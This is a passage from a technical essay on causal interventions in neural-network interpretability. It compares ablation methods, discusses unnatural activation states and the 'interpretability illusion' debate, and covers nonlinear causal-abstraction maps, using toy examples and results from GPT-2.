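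|---|---|---|
| Set a to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set a to 0 or 1, equally often | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Set both a and b to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set a and b independently, each to 0 or 1 equally often | 0.81 | 1 |
| Set a and b to the same value, 0 or 1 equally often | 1 | 1 |

A wider range of values can therefore make up for setting only one unit, because setting either unit to 1 is enough to fix c. If c were an AND gate, zeroing either unit would fix c at 0, and setting either one to 1 would do nothing. A study that only uses zero ablation is thus more likely to find components that are necessary than components that are each sufficient.

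Trying both values of a variable doesn't always reveal its effect. In Ay and Polani's example, a unit records whether two copies of a coin differ. Setting only the coin never changes the unit, however often each value is used, because both copies follow the coin. If the experimenter also fixes one of the copies, setting the coin determines whether the copies differ, and the information flow is 1 bit. Self-repair causes a similar problem, because a backup may hide the effect of any single intervention on the main route.

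Setting every unit independently at random is not neutral either, because it can make a group that fully controls an output look almost irrelevant. Suppose that ten units copy the input bit and feed the same OR gate, whose output is c. If an experimenter sets all ten independently, c is 0 only when all ten are 0, which happens on average once in 1,024 runs. The information flow from the group to c is then about 0.01 bits, even though the distribution is uniform over the 1,024 joint states. If the experimenter sets all ten to the same random value, the flow is 1 bit.

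Testing every group soon becomes impractical. A set of 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. Larger groups can matter too: if ten copies feed an OR gate, all ten would have to be zeroed together to reveal their effect. One shortcut is to look for units that nearly always agree in natural data and set those together. This would find a and b easily, but not a backup that is inactive until the main route fails.

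Joint interventions that do find an effect also require caution, because setting a and b independently makes the two units disagree in half of the runs, while no input to the network makes them disagree.

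## Interventions that put a network into unnatural states

Training shapes a network's behaviour only for the combinations of activations that the training data produce, and many interventions create other combinations. The network may not respond sensibly to these, unlike an OR gate, which gives a sensible answer when its two inputs disagree even if they never disagree in practice. An effect measured in such a state is real, but it may have nothing to do with what the component does without intervention.

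### Ways of removing a component

An ablation replaces a component's activation to find out what the network loses without it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the common replacements and proposes a new one, optimal ablation.

| Ablation | Replacement | What the effect measures | Unnatural states it can create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The loss from switching the component off | 0 may be far outside the component's usual range |
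| Mean | The average over a data set | The loss from removing all variation between inputs | The average may be a value that never occurs |
| Noise | The original value plus random noise | How sensitive later layers are to errors in the value | The noise can move the activation in directions in which it never varies |
| Resample | The value from a random input | The loss from receiving another input's value | The value is natural but can conflict with the other activations |
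| Counterfactual | The value from a matched input | The effect of changing one piece of information | The same conflict, but usually smaller |
| Optimal | The constant that changes the network's predictions least | The smallest loss possible with no information about the input | The constant may never occur, and may still conflict with the other activations |

The choice of ablation can decide whether a component seems to matter. Suppose a component h is 1 on half of the inputs and 3 on the rest, and a later unit computes z = |h − 2|. Then z is 1 on every input, so the variation in h doesn't affect it. Zero ablation changes z to 2. Mean ablation sets h to 2, a value it never normally takes, and changes z to 0. Resample ablation leaves z at 1, which is the right result if the goal is to measure what h normally does.

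Resample ablation can also give misleading results. In Ay and Polani's example, a unit is 1 when two copies of a coin flip differ, so it is normally always 0. Replacing one copy with its value from a random input makes the copies differ, and the unit 1, half the time.

Li and Janson call this effect spoofing, meaning that the replacement gives later layers false information. They distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information that the component carried. Optimal ablation is meant to measure only deletion. The average loss from a random replacement that doesn't depend on the input is an average of the losses from constant replacements, so the best constant does at least as well. Any loss above the best constant's loss must come from spoofing. Li and Janson acknowledge that even the best constant may still cause some spoofing. In the example with the two copies, setting one of them to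 0 or to 1 still makes the unit wrong half the time.

### How much the ablations disagree

Li and Janson measured the disagreement in GPT-2 small, an early language model, as it completed sentences such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. For each attention head and feed-forward layer, they measured how much an ablation changed the model's predictions. Counterfactual ablation used the same sentences with different names as the matched inputs.

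| Ablation | Effect of optimal ablation as a share of this one's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.59 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.83 |
| Mean of matched inputs | 31.7% | 0.83 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.91 |

For a typical component, zero ablation had about nine times the effect of optimal ablation. The rank correlations matter more for a measure of relevance, because they show that the ablations also differ in which components they rank as most important. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the benchmark because it creates few conflicts when well-matched inputs exist. But it can leave in place some information that helps with the task, so agreement with it doesn't prove accuracy.

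The choice of ablation method also affects how good a circuit looks. A circuit is a small set of connections that is supposed to perform a task by itself. Researchers had earlier found one by hand for the names task. When Li and Janson ablated everything outside the circuit with the other methods they tested, an automatic search found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss than the one found by hand. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the one found by hand. However, the constants in optimal ablation are fitted to the task and may make up for part of what a circuit lacks.

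A third comparison concerned how GPT-2 XL, a larger model, recalls facts such as the city that a landmark is in. The experimenter corrupts the subject of the sentence, usually with noise that has three times the normal standard deviation, then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much of the lost probability of the right answer returns. Li and Janson replaced the subject with an optimal constant. For groups of five attention layers at the last word, the largest recovery was 42.6% with the constant and 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The recovery was therefore spread over many more layers with noise.

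### When an unnatural state is harmless

Conflicts also arise within a single activation vector if an experimenter replaces only part of it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is hard to avoid. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Such swaps always give natural activations only if every combination of values that the coordinates naturally take is itself natural. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes meet this condition.

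Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on language models with seven or eight billion parameters. One adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation, another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the third copies a learned part of an activation from another input. In each case, the altered activations differed more from natural activations than two samples of natural activations differed from each other.

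Whether this matters depends on what later layers do with the difference. If the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix W, adding any vector v in the null space of W (where Wv = 0) has no effect. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a feature, changing its value from 5 to 2 can create a combination of values that never occurs naturally but leaves the behaviour unchanged. Grant and colleagues call such divergences harmless, but only for particular claims. A change that doesn't affect the output can still alter a layer in between, so it could invalidate a claim about that layer.

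A harmful divergence activates a pathway that is inactive in normal use. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that sorts inputs into classes A and B. The circuit has three hidden units and outputs A if their sum is above zero. Each class has two natural states. Adding the average difference between the classes to either B state changes the output to A, as intended. But for one of the B states, the change comes entirely from the third hidden unit, which is zero in all four natural states.

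Grant and colleagues check this by moving the altered state to the nearest point between the two natural A states. The answer is then no longer A, which they take as confirmation that the original effect came from leaving the natural states. This doesn't quite follow, because that point is the midpoint of the two A states, where the sum is exactly zero, so the circuit wouldn't classify the average A state as A either. As in mean ablation, the midpoint of natural states can itself be unnatural. The other B state also loses its effect when moved there, even though its answer had changed through a unit that natural A states use.

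Some harmful effects appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, an additional context input can produce a third answer, C. This requires a context value above 1.25 from the natural states (the paper says 1), but only above 0.75 after the intervention. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would see the expected answer, A, every time. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting how far the interventions move activations from natural ones.

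They also propose a remedy for methods that learn which part of an activation to replace. During training, a penalty pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural activations that have the intended values. If the intervention is meant to combine "first name" from one sentence with "past tense" from another, the average is taken over real sentences with both properties. On a seven-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without reducing accuracy. In a simulated task with ten classes, training only on closeness to these averages, rather than on behaviour, cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with both kinds of training. The interventions learned from closeness also worked better on classes left out of training.

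The remedy reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out, because the size of a divergence doesn't determine whether it is harmful. It also needs natural examples of the intended combination. In the experiment on the large model, the data set contained too few of these, so the researchers had to generate more.

### A direction that works only when patched

An interchange intervention tests a hypothesis about what an activation stores by replacing it with the corresponding activation from another input. If the activation records which of two names came first, replacing it with one from a sentence with the opposite order should make the network answer as if the order were reversed. Interchange accuracy is the share of trials in which the network gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. Since a feature may be spread over many units, distributed alignment search (DAS) learns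 which direction in activation space to copy, training it to produce the predicted answers.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that intervening along such a direction can have the intended effect even if the network doesn't use it. The paper's toy network turns an input x into three hidden units, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output doesn't depend on h₁. It does depend on h₂, but h₂ is always 0, so only h₃ carries x to the output.

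On x = 1, the network's hidden state is (1, 0, 1). Suppose we patch in the value from a run on x = 5 along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so the patch adds 4, split equally between the two units. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the patch takes the difference in h₁, which has no effect on the output, and adds half of it to h₂, which is normally inactive. This makes the direction seem to store the input when it doesn't.

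Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the names task. They used DAS to look for a direction that stores the order of the names, first in a feed-forward layer and then in the running sum between layers. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured as a difference in log probability. A reduction above 100% means that the patch reversed the preference on average.

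| Part replaced | Feed-forward layer | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of the direction that later steps read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the running sum, all three patches have similar effects, as expected if the direction stores the order. In the feed-forward layer, the effect mostly disappears after removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, and replacing the whole activation has no such effect. The illusion can easily arise in this layer because it reduces 3,072 hidden units to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

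### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They test h₃ in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the true carrier of the signal, by removing its unread part. Patching what remains raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, not to 5, so this test would wrongly reject h₃.

This figure depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than unit length. Rescaling it to unit length gives an output of 5, the full effect, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. Even with rescaling, the test can't distinguish h₃ from the illusory direction in this network. The output reads only one direction, so the readable parts of the two are identical after rescaling, and both pass. The test should be more informative in GPT-2, where the feed-forward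 layer reads 768 directions.

Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the feed-forward direction produced the predicted answer in only 4.2% of trials, which they consider a failure to find any structure. They add that a 50% reduction in preference can be trivial, for example when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But patching this direction does have a substantial effect, because the model started with average odds of about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in preference would bring these down to roughly 6 to 1. A few components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

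Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues found illusory directions for recalling facts, but they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Success therefore shows little more than that some direction can make the model return the other fact's answer.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues also found the order of the names in the running sum, with an interchange accuracy of 70%, compared with 4% in the feed-forward layer. They disagree about whether a pathway that opens only under patching is a discovery about the network or a mistake. For a measure of relevance, it can be both. The toy network does output 5 from the state (3, 2, 1), but this is no evidence that h₂ matters to any output the network produces normally.

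Wu and colleagues also state that interchange interventions stay among natural activations by construction. The copied values are natural, but the resulting states need not be. Even patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), which no input can produce because h₁ and h₃ are always equal without intervention. That state is harmless because nothing reads h₁.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS looks for variables with a linear map that rotates the activations into new coordinates, but causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues (2025) allow nonlinear maps too in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. As Grant and colleagues summarise the result, any algorithm can then be matched to a network, under several assumptions that include a powerful enough nonlinear map.

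In one small network, a hidden layer copies two input bits into h₁ and h₂, and the network outputs 1 if they differ. One algorithm for this task keeps both bits and compares them at the end, which is what the network does. Another compares them first and stores only the result, v. An experimenter can map the hidden state to the second algorithm by relabeling it with two new coordinates, v, which is 1 if h₁ and h₂ differ, and w, which equals h₂. If the experimenter then copies v from another input, keeps w and converts back to h₁ and h₂, the output always equals the new v. The second algorithm therefore gets an interchange accuracy of 100%, although the hidden layer doesn't compare the bits.

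To extend this trick to other algorithms, the network must give the same answers as the algorithm when nobody intervenes. Different inputs must also produce different activations, so that the map can recover every variable the algorithm might use. An intervention on the algorithm can give its variables combinations of values that no input produces. The map needs a spare activation for each of these combinations, and the later layers must turn that activation into the answer the algorithm predicts. Continuous activations leave a lot of room for this, but the map may have to be as complicated as a lookup table. High accuracy could then reflect what the map has learned instead of what the network computes.

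Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, use the same change of coordinates to show that setting v to 0, which looks like an ordinary intervention in the new coordinates, copies h₂ into h₁ in the original ones. The problem is that the value given to h₁ then depends on the current state. They also divide the coordinates into blocks, with one concept per block, and show that an invertible map preserves every causal abstraction built on those blocks if and only if it relabels the values within each block and then moves coordinates to new positions. Any other invertible map breaks at least one abstraction, though it may preserve others.

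On this account, nonlinearity is acceptable inside a block but not when it mixes blocks. This restriction is useful, but it assumes that the researcher already knows what the blocks are.

The causal information bottleneck also allows any grouping of states, but it can't create a spurious effect in this way because it sets the whole layer to one of the layer's states, and no encoder gives more control than the layer itself. For this network, with the output as the target, it would return v, which correctly summarizes how the layer affects the output. But this doesn't mean that the layer has already compared the bits.

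### Internal targets and natural states

Using an internal target doesn't prevent any of these problems, because the unnatural state arises at the component the experimenter sets. It also means that fewer divergences are harmless, since a change can alter the target without affecting the output.

An internal target makes some unnatural effects easier to notice, because the experimenter can check whether the target behaves as it normally does. Makelov and colleagues made a similar check on the feed-forward layer. Normally, the layer's output along the direction that matters to later attention heads hardly differed between the two orders of names. After the patch, the difference was large and had the opposite sign.

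Optimal ablation uses the constant that minimises the change in the network's output, so it needs a new definition for an internal target. The natural substitute is the constant that changes the target least, but that constant depends on the target. For the component that is either 1 or 3, the best constant for z = |h − 2| is 1 or 3. For a unit that copies h, the constant with the smallest squared error is 2. The component's scores for these two targets would then come from different interventions.

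The nonlinear-map problem can get worse if a researcher learns a map for the target as well as the component, because the second map gives even more freedom to make the two match. Choosing a fixed unit or feature as the target removes this added freedom.

Allowing only natural states avoids this problem, but it can bring back the correlations that interventions were meant to remove. Suppose again that a and b both copy the input, and c copies b. In every natural state a equals b, so the experimenter can only set both to 0 or both to 1. Then c always matches both, and a appears to have as much effect on c as b does. Showing that a has no effect requires a state in which a and b differ, which no input produces.

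The problem comes from the missing combinations, not the correlation itself. If a copied the input with a 10% error rate, all four combinations of a and b would occur. An experimenter could then set a independently of b without leaving the natural states, even though the two would be strongly correlated. Estimating effects from observational data with the backdoor formula also requires these combinations to occur. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, so exact combinations hardly ever recur, and the experimenter has to decide how close an intervened state must be to a natural one.

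If two units never vary separately, an experimenter who insists on natural states has to treat them as one block. The block (a, b) does have 1 bit of control over c, but this measurement doesn't show which unit is responsible. In this small network, the responsible unit can be identified from the weights, because a has no connection to c. The weights are much less useful when many layers separate a component from its target.
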